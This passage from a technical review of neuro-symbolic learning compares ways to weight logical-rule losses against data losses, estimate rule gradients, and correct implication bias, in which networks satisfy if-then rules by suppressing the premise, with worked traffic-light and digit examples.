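The calculation assumes that training reaches the optimum, that both losses cover the same images, and that the network can set p freely. The last assumption fails if the network has separate outputs for red and green, because changing either one also changes the probabilities of the allowed cases. The calculation also assumes that the network can't distinguish the images that carry the forbidden label. If it can't, a probability of 0.10 is never the highest of the four, so the network never reports "both" and a count of violations misses the drift. If it can, for instance because it has memorised those images, the best p is 1/(1 + μ) on them and zero on the others. The average is still q/(1 + μ), but any μ below 1 makes the network report "both" on every image with that label.

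When the labels never break the rule, as in ROAD-R, q is zero and the gradient is p(1 + μ). Both losses then lower p, and μ affects only how fast. Training on other images can still raise p through the weights that all images share, even though the labels no longer favour a violation.

*Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) reports results that are consistent with this. It added the semantic loss with a fixed weight, using rules that language models had translated into logic. Where the translation was equivalent to the intended rule, the average change in F1 was between 0.00 and +0.02. F1 rose by 0.11 to 0.15 on Sudoku, one of the most tightly constrained tasks. The paper suggests that the ordinary classification loss already gives invalid combinations a low probability.

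In practice, training labels sometimes contradict the rules. *A Primal-Dual Formulation for Deep Learning with Constraints* (Nandwani, Pathak and colleagues, 2019) used a dataset that assigns types to people, places and things, with rules that connect each type to its ancestors in a hierarchy. The training labels for 294,781 entities broke these rules 634,544 times, or about twice per entity.

With a constraint layer, the engineer doesn't have to weigh the data against the rules, but the two can still conflict. The layer gives "both" a probability of zero, so an image labelled "both" has an infinite loss, and the engineer has to remove or correct the label before training.

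### Fixed weights and schedules

The simplest approach is to keep μ fixed throughout training. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that this is the wrong default for any requirement that must hold, because μ sets a trade-off between two losses, not the level of violation. In the traffic-light example, an engineer who wants p = 0.001 has to know q to find the right μ, and q differs from rule to rule.

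Ramirez and colleagues illustrate the problem with a classifier whose average predicted probability for one class had to be at least 70%. They tried 20 weights spanning six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the other six raised it to 75% or more. They concede that a finer search between the two groups might find a weight that works. But each attempt requires a full training run, and in another of their examples it took seven runs to find an acceptable weight.

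In the traffic-light example, every target between 0 and q has a matching μ, but with losses of a different shape, there may be no weight that works. For example, Ramirez and colleagues minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x staying below some limit between 0 and 1. If the penalty is c × sin x, any c below 1 gives x = π/2, which exceeds the limit, and any c above 1 gives x = 0, which satisfies the limit but makes cos x as large as possible. No fixed c gives the correct answer, which lies between these two values of x.

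A schedule changes the weight during training. *Logic Tensor Network-Enhanced Generative Adversarial Network* (2026), which applies rules to a network that generates data, raises the weight in a straight line over the first K epochs (passes through the data) and then holds it constant:

μ(e) = μ_start + (e/K) × (μ_end − μ_start)

In one experiment it also adjusts a separate weight for each rule. It multiplies the weight by 1 + η, where η is a small step size, when the rule's truth value is below 0.3, and by 1 − η/2 when the value is above 0.8. Between those thresholds, the factor is 1 + η(0.6 − truth). The weight therefore starts to fall once the truth value passes 0.6, so this scheme is better suited to rules that should influence the output than to rules that must hold.

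De Santis, Park and Zanichelli (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Learning for Predictive Process Monitoring via Two-Stage Logic Tensor Networks*, combine a schedule with the removal of rules. Their networks predict the outcomes of processes such as hospital treatment from records of the steps so far. For the first five epochs the loss is

1 − (0.8 × truth of the labels + 0.2 × truth of the rules)

The system then scores each rule by multiplying its average truth on validation data by exp(−λ × variance), where λ is 1 or 2. With λ = 1, a rule with an average truth of 0.9 and a variance of 0.04 scores 0.86. The system drops rules that score below a threshold and trains for 50 more epochs with the rest.

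On four datasets, this improved F1 by between 0.4 and 10.3 points out of 100 over the same kind of network without rules. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the weights from the effects of adding rules and dropping some of them. De Santis and colleagues report that without the two stages, adding the rules can severely reduce performance. However, the score is biased towards rules that a network trained mostly on data already satisfies, including those it satisfies vacuously. Rules that the data contradict are dropped, whether the error is in the rule or in the labels.

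In the traffic-light example, a schedule changes only the path training takes, and the final p depends only on the final μ. In a real network with many possible solutions, the path can affect which solution training finds, and that is the main reason to use a schedule.

### Raising the weight while violations persist

Primal-dual training lets the engineer specify the acceptable violation and adjusts the weight to reach it. The weight, now called a *multiplier*, usually starts at zero. Training alternates between two updates:

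- μ ← max(0, μ + η × (violation − tolerance))
- network weights ← network weights − step size × gradient of (data loss + μ × violation)

With η = 0, this is ordinary training with a fixed weight μ. Otherwise, μ rises while the violation is above the tolerance and falls while the violation is below it. In the traffic-light example with a tolerance of 0.001, μ stops changing at 99, and the method doesn't require knowing q.

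Getting there can take a long time, because μ grows more slowly as the violation shrinks. If η = 1 and the network fully adapts between updates of μ, bringing p from 0.10 to 0.01 takes about 500 updates, but bringing it to 0.0011 takes about 150,000. A network that obeyed the rule at the start would also drift from it first, since μ is zero until violations appear.

In the classification test by Ramirez and colleagues, 15 of 20 values of η brought the average to the 70% target. The five smallest failed because μ grew too slowly. Accuracy at the target was 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest. The method added 5.2% to the computation in this test and 1.6% in a larger one. *Neural Slack Variables for Shape Constraints* (2026) describes this alternating scheme as standard in deep learning with constraints.

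Nandwani and colleagues applied it to logical rules. They convert each rule into a fuzzy truth value, add up its violations over all training examples, and give each rule one multiplier. They first train without the rules, then make progressively more network updates between multiplier updates, which guarantees convergence to a local solution. The table shows their results for labelling who did what to whom in a sentence (F1) and for the entity types (mean average precision), both out of 100.

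| Task | Training data used | Score without rules | Score with rules | Violations without rules | Violations with rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence roles | 1% | 63.0 | 66.2 | 14,857 | 9,406 |
| Sentence roles | 10% | 76.0 | 77.2 | 7,704 | 5,836 |
| Entity types | 5% | 68.6 | 80.1 | 22,715 | 25 |
| Entity types | 100% | 70.5 | 82.8 | 22,359 | 12 |

The entity results are impressive given how often the training labels broke the rules. But the violation count covers only the network's final decisions, so it doesn't measure how much probability the network still assigns to forbidden combinations. Thousands of violations remain in the sentence task, where the rules refer to grammatical phrases that the network does not receive at test time.

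Nandwani and colleagues searched for the best fixed weight and found that it did about as well on the entity types as their primal-dual method. That weight was the average of the multipliers their method had found. This suggests that primal-dual training is useful mainly because it replaces the search.

Their version has no tolerance, so the total violation must be zero. If some labels break a rule, no finite multiplier can achieve this, and the multiplier keeps rising throughout training. Ramirez and colleagues point out that this growth is a useful sign that a constraint may be impossible to satisfy. An engineer who sees it should check the labels and the rule before raising the tolerance.

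Multipliers can also overshoot. *On PI Controllers for Updating Lagrange Multipliers in Constrained Optimization* (2024) explains that the ordinary update adds up all past violations, so the multiplier may still be high after the network satisfies the constraint. A PI controller, a standard tool in engineering, reduces the overshoot by also responding to the current violation. Another remedy resets the multiplier to zero once the constraint holds. In the traffic-light example, however, p stays at 0.001 only because μ is 99, so a reset would let p climb back towards 0.10.

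One multiplier per rule controls only the average violation. If the network recognises the images labelled "both", an average of 0.001 means p = 0.01 on those images and zero elsewhere. As with any penalty, violations can also return on new data. *Optimization Learning* (2025) uses multipliers to train networks that predict solutions to optimisation problems. According to the paper, the method can greatly reduce violations but almost always leaves some on unseen cases.

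*Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction* replaces the weight with a quantity that training estimates. It treats the violation S of a rule as a random quantity that should be zero, with a spread δ, and adds approximately this term to the loss:

ln δ + S²/(2δ²)

The algorithm keeps resetting δ according to the average violation. As violations shrink, δ shrinks and the factor 1/δ² grows, which counteracts the penalty's weakening as the model comes close to satisfying the rules.

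The paper's test used CIFAR100, a set of photos in 100 classes that form 20 groups. The rule required the network to give each group a total probability of either 0 or 1. The table shows the percentage of cases in which three types of network satisfied the rule. The range for primal-dual training covers the two sets of fuzzy operators that Nandwani and colleagues proposed.

| Network | No rules | Primal-dual | Estimated spread |
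|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 63.0 | 57.5–57.7 | 81.1 |
| ResNet50 | 48.5 | 63.9–69.2 | 87.2 |
| DenseNet100 | 39.7 | 53.5–54.9 | 88.2 |

Primal-dual training lowered compliance on VGG16, so adapting the weight does not always help. The new method did best on all three networks, but it also translates the rules into a loss differently, so the table doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the weighting.

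### Altering gradients that conflict

Other methods change the gradients directly. They come from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks whose gradients may point in opposing directions. The usual measure of this conflict is *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for exactly opposite ones.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, introduced PCGrad, which removes the conflicting part of each gradient. If the cosine similarity of g₁ and g₂ is negative, it replaces g₁ with

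g₁ − (g₁ · g₂ / ‖g₂‖²) × g₂

and does the same for g₂ with the roles reversed. For example, suppose a network has two weights, the data gradient is (−4, 1) and the rule gradient is (1, 1). Their plain sum is (−3, 2), and a small step against it lowers the data loss but raises the rule loss. PCGrad changes the gradients to (−2.5, 2.5) and about (0.29, 1.18). A small step against their sum, (−2.21, 3.68), lowers both losses.

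The multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA) instead finds the shortest weighted average of the gradients. *Regularity-Aware Stochastic MGDA with Adaptive Per-Iterate Conflict-Avoidant Update* (2026) states that a step against this average reduces every loss until the average is zero. At that point, no small step can reduce one loss without increasing another, and the algorithm stops.

This is a serious limitation when labels contradict a rule. In the traffic-light example, for any p between 0 and q, the labels push p up and the rule pushes it down, so the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions. PCGrad reduces both to zero. At p = 0.001, for example, MGDA gives the rule 99 times the weight of the data, which is exactly the μ that keeps p there. Neither method moves the network, so the result depends on where training started. The table gives the final p for q = 0.10, assuming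 that every step uses the whole dataset and training runs long enough.

| Method | Starting from p = 0.001 | Starting from p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weight of 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Schedule ending at 9 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Primal-dual, tolerance 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| PCGrad or MGDA | 0.001 | 0.10 |

Stopping is the desired result if the network already obeys the rule, but if it doesn't, these methods let it break the rule as much as the labels do. Yu and colleagues prove that PCGrad can stop at such points, but they expect random batches to keep the gradients from being exactly opposed in practice. In the traffic-light example, a batch with no "both" labels would lower p and a batch that contains any would usually have no effect, so p would slowly fall towards zero even though nobody chose that target.

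The evidence for these methods comes mostly from other problems. Yu and colleagues report that PCGrad improved multi-task reinforcement learning by more than 30 percentage points. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) proves that PCGrad amounts to reweighting the losses at each step. *Learning Zero-Shot Subject-Driven Video Generation Using 1% Compute* (2025) found only marginal gains from PCGrad, and its analysis suggests that the method matters only in an early phase when the gradients conflict strongly. *MGDA-Decoupled* (2026) reports that standard MGDA often gives too much priority to objectives with small gradients. A nearly satisfied rule has a small gradient, as the factor of 99 illustrates.

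The closest applications of PCGrad and MGDA to background knowledge involve cause and effect. *Enhancing the Performance of Neural Networks Through Causal Discovery* (2023) applies a PCGrad-style projection to losses from data and domain knowledge. *Robust Causal Discovery under Imperfect Structural Constraints* (2025) uses MGDA to balance data against constraints that may be wrong, after a warm-up on data alone. Neither paper involves logical rules about concepts in images, so both methods remain speculative choices for training with such rules.

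### When the rule's gradient is only approximate

All these methods assume that the gradient of the rule loss is correct. For large sets of rules, the exact calculation can require too much computation, so the engineer has to use an estimate.

Maene, Derkinderen and De Raedt (2024), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Neurosymbolic Learning*, show that the gradient is as hard to compute as the probability itself. The derivative of the probability that a rule holds, with respect to the probability of one concept, is

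P(rule holds, given that the concept is true) − P(rule holds, given that it is false)

In the earlier traffic light example, with independent outputs p(red) = 0.7 and p(green) = 0.6, the derivative with respect to p(red) is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. Each term is a weighted model count, so computing the derivative exactly is #P-complete. Even finding an estimate that is probably within a chosen percentage of the true value is NP-hard in general.

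The obvious estimator draws random assignments from the network's probabilities and checks which ones satisfy the rule. This fails early in training because assignments that satisfy the rule may be extremely rare. If 20 concepts each have a probability of 0.5 and only one assignment is allowed, about one sample in a million will match it. Sampling becomes practical once the network is confident. When Maene and colleagues trained a network to add four-digit numbers from images of their digits, the sampled gradients became accurate after about 700 training steps.

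Sampling becomes accurate when a single explanation holds most of the probability, even if that explanation is wrong. A network that has confidently learned a reasoning shortcut also meets this condition, so sampling can become accurate too late to influence which concepts the network learns. Maene and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, the number of wrong concepts that sampling can tolerate doesn't grow with the size of the problem. Labelling some of the concepts is therefore not always enough to make sampling work.

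Their own estimator, WeightME, samples only assignments that satisfy the rule. For each sample it records 1/p if the concept is true and −1/(1 − p) if it is false, where p is the concept's probability, and averages these values. For the traffic light, assignments with red on make up 48.3% of the probability the rule allows, so the expected value is 0.483/0.7 − 0.517/0.3 = −1.03. Apart from the sign, this matches the exact derivative of the semantic loss calculated earlier. The number of samples need not grow with the size of the rules, but drawing them requires a solver for logical formulas, which can be slow.

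Maene and colleagues compared estimated and exact gradients at the start of training, on formulas from three years of a model-counting competition and on the ROAD-R requirements. The table gives average cosine similarities.

| Estimator | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | ROAD-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeightME, 100 samples | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Product fuzzy operators | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
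| Gödel fuzzy operators | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Ordinary sampling, 10,000 samples | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.01 |

For the driving rules, the product operators take little compute and come close to the exact direction, so an engineer with similar rules may lose little by using them. The Gödel operators do badly because they pass the gradient to only one concept at a time.

A good direction at the start doesn't guarantee successful training. In a second experiment, the fast approximate methods had up to 10,000 steps to satisfy 33 of the easier competition formulas, and none succeeded consistently, even when some of the concepts were labelled. Exact solvers could handle all of these formulas, and none of the slower approximations fully matched the exact compiler's speed. The comparison favours exact methods somewhat, since Maene and colleagues included only formulas that such methods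 could solve. Still, the results are a good reason to try exact compilation first.

If compilation takes too long, the engineer can stop it early and use a partial circuit. AIhub's *Learning from logical constraints with lower- and upper-bound arithmetic circuits* (2026), an article by the developers of the LUBAC method, explains that a circuit covering only some of the satisfying assignments can reverse the gradient. In the traffic light example, a circuit that contains only "red without green" computes p(red) × (1 − p(green)). Its derivative with respect to p(red) is +0.4, whereas the true value is −0.6, so training would raise p(red) when it should lower it.

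LUBAC adds a second circuit built from the rule-breaking assignments found so far. The first circuit gives a lower bound on the probability that the rule holds, and the second gives an upper bound. Together they bound the error in the gradient. In the example, knowing only that "red without green" is allowed places the derivative between −0.6 and +1. Finding that "red and green" is forbidden lowers the upper limit to +0.4, and finding that "green without red" is allowed lowers it to −0.2. The derivative is then certain to be negative, even though the search hasn't examined the fourth case.

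According to the article, using both circuits gave more stable results than using either alone and added almost no computing time, although a single circuit sometimes generalised better. The tests involved learning the probabilities in Bayesian networks, which are graphs of dependent variables, rather than training an image network. The bounds can also be too loose to determine the sign.

A reversed gradient is especially harmful in primal-dual training because the faulty step increases the violation, which raises the multiplier, and the next step then pushes harder in the same wrong direction. Checking the network's actual outputs against the rules requires no circuit, so an engineer can monitor violations separately and stop training if they grow along with the multiplier.

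## Stopping the network from satisfying a rule by never triggering it

Adjusting the weight of a rule doesn't help if the network can satisfy the rule without triggering it. When a network with a separate output for the action breaks the rule "if there is a pedestrian, stop", training can remove the violation by raising the probability of "stop" or by lowering the probability of "pedestrian". Common losses mostly push the probability of "pedestrian" down.

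### Why most of the gradient falls on the premise

Let x be the probability of the premise, "pedestrian", and y the probability of the conclusion, "stop". With the product operator, the truth value of the rule is 1 − x + xy, so the loss is 1 minus this, or x(1 − y). Its derivatives are

- with respect to x: 1 − y
- with respect to y: −x

A gradient step therefore lowers the premise in proportion to 1 − y and raises the conclusion in proportion to x. *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models* (2026) notes that fuzzy if-then rules in general can become true in either of these ways.

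Suppose a batch contains 100 unlabelled frames. In 90 of them the road is empty, and the network gives x = 0.1 and y = 0.1. In the other 10 the network detects a pedestrian but still predicts "go", with x = 0.9 and y = 0.1.

| Frames | Loss per frame | Total push on "pedestrian" | Total push on "stop" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 with an empty road | 0.09 | 81 down | 9 up |
| 10 with a pedestrian | 0.81 | 9 down | 9 up |
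| Whole batch | | 90 down | 18 up |

These numbers are gradients on the truth values, summed over the batch. Training changes the logits, and the gradient on each logit is the gradient on its truth value times p(1 − p). That factor is 0.09 for both p = 0.1 and p = 0.9, so the ratio is still 5 to 1 here.

Lowering "pedestrian" on an empty road is correct, but the same weights compute "pedestrian" for every frame. If the network doesn't yet distinguish well between empty roads and roads where someone is crossing, the updates from the empty-road frames also lower "pedestrian" where someone is crossing.

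The imbalance shrinks as the network becomes confident. If x were 0.01 on the empty roads, the ratio for the logits would fall from 5 to about 1.8. Labels for the premise therefore give some protection by helping the network become confident.

*Reduced Implication-bias Logic Loss for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, by He, Dai and Li, defines a loss as having implication bias if, for every premise value x close to 0 (false), there is some conclusion value y at which lowering x further still makes the rule truer. The paper shows that several common fuzzy operators have this bias. One of them gives the rule the truth value max(1 − x, y), which puts the whole gradient on the premise whenever x + y is below 1. Each empty road then pushes "pedestrian" down with a gradient of size 1 and doesn't affect "stop".

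The semantic loss also tends to lower the premise more than it raises the conclusion. If the two outputs are independent, the loss for this rule is −ln(1 − x(1 − y)). Its derivatives are the earlier ones divided by 1 − x(1 − y), which is small when the violation is severe, so the 10 pedestrian frames count for more. The total push becomes 136 down on the premise and 57 up on the conclusion, so the premise still receives 2.4 times as much.

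### Why training still has to lower the premise

Van Krieken uses the rule "all ravens are black" to argue against blocking the gradient on the premise as a remedy. If a network classifies an object as a raven but not black, the colour label, the raven label or both may be wrong, or the object may be a real exception. Most things that aren't black aren't ravens, so the raven label is the most likely error, and lowering confidence in the premise is usually the right correction.

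He tested this with handwritten digits, of which 1% were labelled. The rules connected the digits to a second output, which predicted whether two images show the same digit. One rule was "if both images are zeros, they show the same digit". The table compares four versions of "if-then". A push counts as correct if it is on a conclusion that is in fact true or on a premise that is in fact false.

| Truth of "if-then" | Gradient on the conclusion | Correct pushes on the conclusion | Correct pushes on the premise | Digit accuracy |
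|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 − x + xy | 9% | 73% | 98% | 96.3% |
| max(1 − x, y) | 8% | 82% | 98% | 95.7% |
| min(1, 1 − x + y) | 50% | 7% | 93% | 96.0% |
| 1 if x ≤ y, otherwise y | 100% | 5% | none made | 90.5% |

The network reached 95.2% without any rules. The version in the last row, which never lowers the premise, did much worse because 95% of its pushes raised false conclusions.

The high share of correct pushes on the premise is easy to reach, because two random digits are both zeros only about 1% of the time. Lowering that premise on every pair would be correct in about 99% of cases but would teach the network little about what a zero looks like.

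### A network that lost a concept it had

He, Dai and Li show the harm in a small artificial dataset of four clusters of points. Each point has one of four colours and one of four shapes, and each colour matches exactly one shape. For example, all blue points are circles and all circles are blue. The training labels give only the shape. The network has one hidden layer and separate sets of outputs for shape and colour.

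The network was trained with the product version of a single rule, either "if blue, then circle" or "if circle, then blue". It predicted the colours correctly at the start, but after training it no longer classified any point as blue. Most points are neither blue nor circles, and although the loss on each of them is small, together they contribute much of the gradient.

Losing "blue" is drift in the literal sense. In one of the two cases, the network also got shapes wrong despite having labels for them. This is probably because "circle" is the premise of the second rule, so the rule loss pushed "circle" down while the labels pushed it up.

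### Giving less weight to frames the rule doesn't concern

Frames that don't trigger the rule have a small loss, 0.09 in the example against 0.81 for the pedestrian frames. He, Dai and Li use this to reduce their influence without having to know which frames they are. They propose three ways to reweight the losses:

- square every loss
- drop every loss below a threshold
- square the losses below the threshold and leave the rest unchanged

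Squaring works because the gradient of a squared loss is the original gradient times twice the loss. For an empty road, the push on "pedestrian" becomes 2 × 0.09 × 0.9 = 0.162. For a pedestrian frame, it becomes 2 × 0.81 × 0.9 = 1.458. With a threshold of 0.1, the totals for the batch are:

| Loss | Push on "pedestrian" | Push on "stop" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 down | 18 up | 5.0 |
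| Squared | 29.2 down | 16.2 up | 1.8 |
| Small losses dropped | 9 down | 9 up | 1.0 |
| Small losses squared | 23.6 down | 10.6 up | 2.2 |

When He, Dai and Li drop small losses, they average over the remaining examples only. Dropping the empty roads leaves the average push on "pedestrian" at 0.9 (90/100 before, 9/10 after), but it makes the average push on "stop", the useful part of the gradient, five times as strong, raising it from 0.18 to 0.9.

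With a threshold of 0.05, all the empty roads would stay in the calculation and nothing would change. In a sensitivity test with an incomplete set of rules, accuracy fell once the threshold was as low as 0.001. Above that, accuracy was stable apart from a slight decline as the threshold discarded more of the useful examples.

None of the three methods changes the balance within a single frame. For x = 0.9 and y = 0.1, the original loss and every reweighted version push "pedestrian" down exactly as hard as they push "stop" up. If only these two values changed, in very small steps, x² − (1 − y)² would stay constant during training. The frame would therefore end at x = 0 and y = 1, with the network correctly predicting "stop" but no longer detecting the pedestrian. Van Krieken gives a similar example, in which predictions of 0.6 for "raven" and 0.5 for "black" end at about 0.3 and 1.

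Reweighting also can't easily bring back a concept that training has already suppressed. If x has fallen to 0.05 on a frame with a pedestrian, the loss is at most 0.05, so the method treats the frame like an empty road.

### Results with few labels and missing rules

He, Dai and Li expected implication bias to do most harm when labels are scarce or rules are missing. Their main test uses equations made of four images, such as 1 + 5 = 06. The 100 rules have the form "if the first digit is 5 and the second is 2, the third is 0 and the fourth is 7". In the hardest version, each class of photos in the CIFAR-10 dataset stands for one digit. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs.

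| Loss for the rules | 8 labelled images per class | 1 labelled image per class |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzy, not reweighted | 18.9 | 19.0 |
| Semantic loss | 72.7 | 67.9 |
| Squared | 85.0 | 85.8 |
| Small losses dropped | 85.5 | 85.8 |
| Small losses squared | 81.4 | 83.2 |

An accuracy of 86% from one labelled photo per class is striking, but it depends heavily on the structure of the task. Every unlabelled photo belongs to a correct equation, so once the network recognises most classes, the equations can correct the rest. The mixed version is the weakest of the three methods in this table, although He, Dai and Li write that squaring did worse than the other two. The table agrees with the example batch, where the mixed version left a larger imbalance than squaring.

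The comparison has two weaknesses. The fuzzy loss and its reweighted versions all used the same weight of 0.7 relative to the label loss, although reweighting changes the size of the loss. The original version might have worked with a smaller weight. The semantic loss had a tuned weight, but He, Dai and Li compiled each rule separately to save computation, so they didn't test the exact loss for the whole set of rules. Even with the rules compiled separately, the semantic loss took about three times as much computation as the reweighted losses.

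Other runs reduced the number of rules from 100 to 40. Accuracy tended to fall for every method, but the reweighted losses were more stable. These runs used 100 labelled images for the two simpler datasets and 2,000 for CIFAR-10.

The benefit nearly vanished on a second task, which used the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and rules such as "if it is a shark, it is a fish". With one labelled image per class, class accuracy was 23.0% without rules, 22.9% with the ordinary fuzzy loss and 23.6% with the best reweighted one. With ten per class, the accuracies were 45.2%, 44.5% and 45.6%. He, Dai and Li attribute this to the rules, since knowing that an image shows a fish doesn't determine which kind of fish it is. Reweighting removes a harmful push, but the remaining push is useful only if the rule contains enough information.

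Van Krieken's experiments also suggest that squaring has limits. When he combined the truth values of all examples with a formula based on squared errors, the conclusion's share of the gradient rose from 14% to 46%, but accuracy barely changed, from 96.3% to 96.2%. The share of correct pushes on the premise fell from 96% to 72%. His network had about 600 labelled digits and already scored 95.2% without rules, so it needed rules much less than a network with one labelled photo per class.

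### Why "if and only if" is not a general remedy

Another idea is to make the rule work in both directions, so that "if there is a pedestrian, stop" becomes "stop if and only if there is a pedestrian". A network that never reports pedestrians would then break the rule each time it stopped. Logic programmers call this *Clark's completion*. It combines all the rules that share a conclusion into one, under which the conclusion holds exactly when at least one of their premises does.

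The completed rule is correct only if the list of premises is complete. If the engineers wrote a rule for pedestrians but none for red lights, the completed rule is false. On a frame with a red light and no pedestrian, the correct action is "stop", but the rule requires a pedestrian. With y = 1, the loss for the reverse direction is 1 − x, so training raises "pedestrian" at full strength on a frame that doesn't contain one. The concept then fires for red lights instead of never firing.

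The same happens with the equations. If the rules cover 5 + 2 = 07 but not 3 + 4 = 07, the completed rules count a correctly read "3 + 4 = 07" as a violation. When He, Dai and Li tested completion on this task, accuracy dropped as they removed rules.

They give a second reason that applies even to complete rules. Completion joins many premises with "or", and some fuzzy operators handle long lists badly. The Łukasiewicz "or" adds up the truth values and caps the sum at 1. If ten premises have a truth value of 0.1 each, the combined premise therefore counts as fully true, even though the network rates each one as unlikely.

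### Learning how each input satisfies the rule

*Learning with Logical Constraints but without Shortcut Satisfaction*, by Zenan Li and colleagues, takes a different approach. The rule "if P then Q" means the same as "not P, or Q", and the method learns which of these two alternatives applies to each input. The cost of "not P" is x, and the cost of Q is 1 − y. The loss for the rule is a weighted average of the two costs:

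τx + (1 − τ)(1 − y)

The weight τ, called a *dual variable*, lies between 0 and 1 and starts at 0.5. Training adjusts both τ and the network to lower the loss. The derivative of the loss with respect to τ is x − (1 − y), so training shifts weight towards whichever alternative currently has the lower loss. The gradient has magnitude τ for the premise and 1 − τ for the conclusion.

On an empty road with x = 0.1 and y = 0.1, the costs are 0.1 and 0.9. The weight τ rises towards 1, and the pressure to raise "stop" fades. In a frame with a pedestrian, where x = 0.9 and y = 0.3, the costs are 0.9 and 0.7. τ falls towards 0, so training focuses on raising "stop" and gradually stops lowering "pedestrian". Reweighting can't do this because it never changes the balance between raising "stop" and lowering "pedestrian" within a frame.

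The direction of training still depends on the network's current predictions. If the network is unsure about a pedestrian, with x = 0.4 and y = 0.1, satisfying the rule means either lowering x by 0.4 or raising y by 0.9, and training moves towards "no pedestrian". The method therefore needs something else, such as labels on other images, to keep the premise high where it is true.

In the long run, τ selects the smaller cost, but using the minimum from the start can stop training too early, as Li and colleagues show with a small example. A number v must satisfy either v² ≤ −1, which is impossible, or 3v ≥ 2. The costs are v² + 1 and 2 − 3v, as long as the second is positive. At v = 0 they are 1 and 2, so the minimum selects the impossible condition, whose gradient there is zero, and training stops. With τ = 0.5, the second condition contributes a gradient of −1.5, which moves v towards a solution.

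For rules joined by "and", the weights move the other way, towards the rule with the highest loss. Li and colleagues prove that once the weights have converged, a stricter rule never has a lower loss than a looser one. A falling loss therefore means the network is getting closer to satisfying the rule, even if it never fully satisfies it.

Another test of the method used handwritten formulas, with the rule that two operators such as + and × can't stand next to each other. With 2% of the training data labelled and 80% unlabelled, the method raised accuracy from 57.4% without the rule to 65.1%, and the share of outputs that obeyed the rule from 64.0% to 82.4%. The best competing method reached 62.9% accuracy, but only 57.5% of its outputs obeyed the rule.

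### The experiments with unlabelled sixes

Li and colleagues also devised the test described earlier, in which the rule "if the rotated image is a 9, the image is a 6" replaces the labels for 6. Takemura and Inoue adapted it in 2026. The table shows the percentage of sixes in the MNIST test set that each network did not classify as a 9 when rotated, and the percentage it classified as a 6 when upright.

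| Method | Original: "9" avoided | Original: sixes recognised | 2026: "9" avoided | 2026: sixes recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 27.4 | 0.0 | 33.0 | 0.0 |
| Semantic loss | 97.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepProbLog | 78.0 | 0.0 | 93.7 | 0.0 |
| Primal-dual, two versions | 44.2 and 63.1 | 0.0 | not tested | not tested |
| DL2 | 91.3 | 0.0 | not tested | not tested |
| Logic Tensor Networks | not tested | not tested | 99.6 | 7.8 |
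| NeurASP | not tested | not tested | 98.8 | 0.0 |
| DeepStochLog | not tested | not tested | 35.0 | 97.7 |
| Matrix method | not tested | not tested | 77.7 | 92.3 |
| Dual variables | 49.7 | 97.7 | 96.9 | 0.0 |

DL2 turns logical rules into losses and multiplies the losses of alternatives joined by "or". For this rule the product is x(1 − y), the loss from the start of this section. The primal-dual networks recognised no sixes either. Raising a rule's weight strengthens the pushes on the premise and the conclusion equally, so it doesn't favour either one.

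The labels are a more likely cause of the failures in the 2026 comparison than an excess of irrelevant examples, which can't explain them because every unlabelled image there is a six. None of the labelled images is a 6, so each one trains the network to lower its "6" output. Only the rule pushes that output up, and the network can satisfy the rule more easily by classifying rotated sixes as something other than 9.

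The choice of images also makes the two successes harder to interpret. When all unlabelled images are sixes, any loss that pushes up the output for "6" teaches the right answer, whether or not the network reads the rotated image as a 9. For this rule, the matrix method's measure of violation is max(0, x − y), which pushes the premise down and the conclusion up equally hard. As one would expect from such a loss, the network recognised 92.3% of the sixes but also avoided "9" for 77.7% of the rotated ones. The second figure doesn't fit Takemura and Inoue's argument that their encoding can satisfy the rule only by classifying the digit.

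It is even less certain what DeepStochLog's result shows about the rule. The part of its program that Takemura and Inoue print converts a 9 in the rotated image to a 6 but doesn't compare that 6 with the network's reading of the upright image, so those lines alone can't teach the network what a six looks like. The full program may make that comparison elsewhere. But if the training query specified that the unlabelled image was a 6, the system would have received the label that the test was supposed to withhold.

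A reversed version of the test adds to this doubt. Takemura and Inoue withheld the labels for 9 and supplied the rule that if the rotated image is a 6, the original is a 9. DeepStochLog recognised 96.2% of the nines, but in 99.0% of cases it did not read the rotated nine as a 6, so by the end of training the rule was almost never triggered. The matrix method recognised 65.6% of the nines and, in 97.9% of cases, did not read the rotated nine as a 6. None of the other systems given the rule recognised any nines.

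### Why the dual variables succeeded once and failed once

The two papers' results differ most on the dual variables. Li and colleagues report that their method recognised 97.7% of sixes, whereas the 2026 rerun recognised none. Sixes make up about a tenth of the test images, so a network that never answers "6" can reach at most about 90% overall accuracy. The original network reached 98.8% and the rerun 83.5%, so a difference in measurement can't explain the gap.

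Takemura and Inoue based their rerun on the code that Li and colleagues had published, and they don't explain the gap. Both groups used similar small image networks, the same optimiser and the same step size. Other parts of the setup differed:

| | Original | 2026 rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | MNIST with the labels for 6 removed | 10,000 samples, each pairing a labelled image with an unlabelled six |
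| Passes through the data | 60 | 5 |
| Batch size | 128 | 32 |
| Runs averaged | 5 | 10 |

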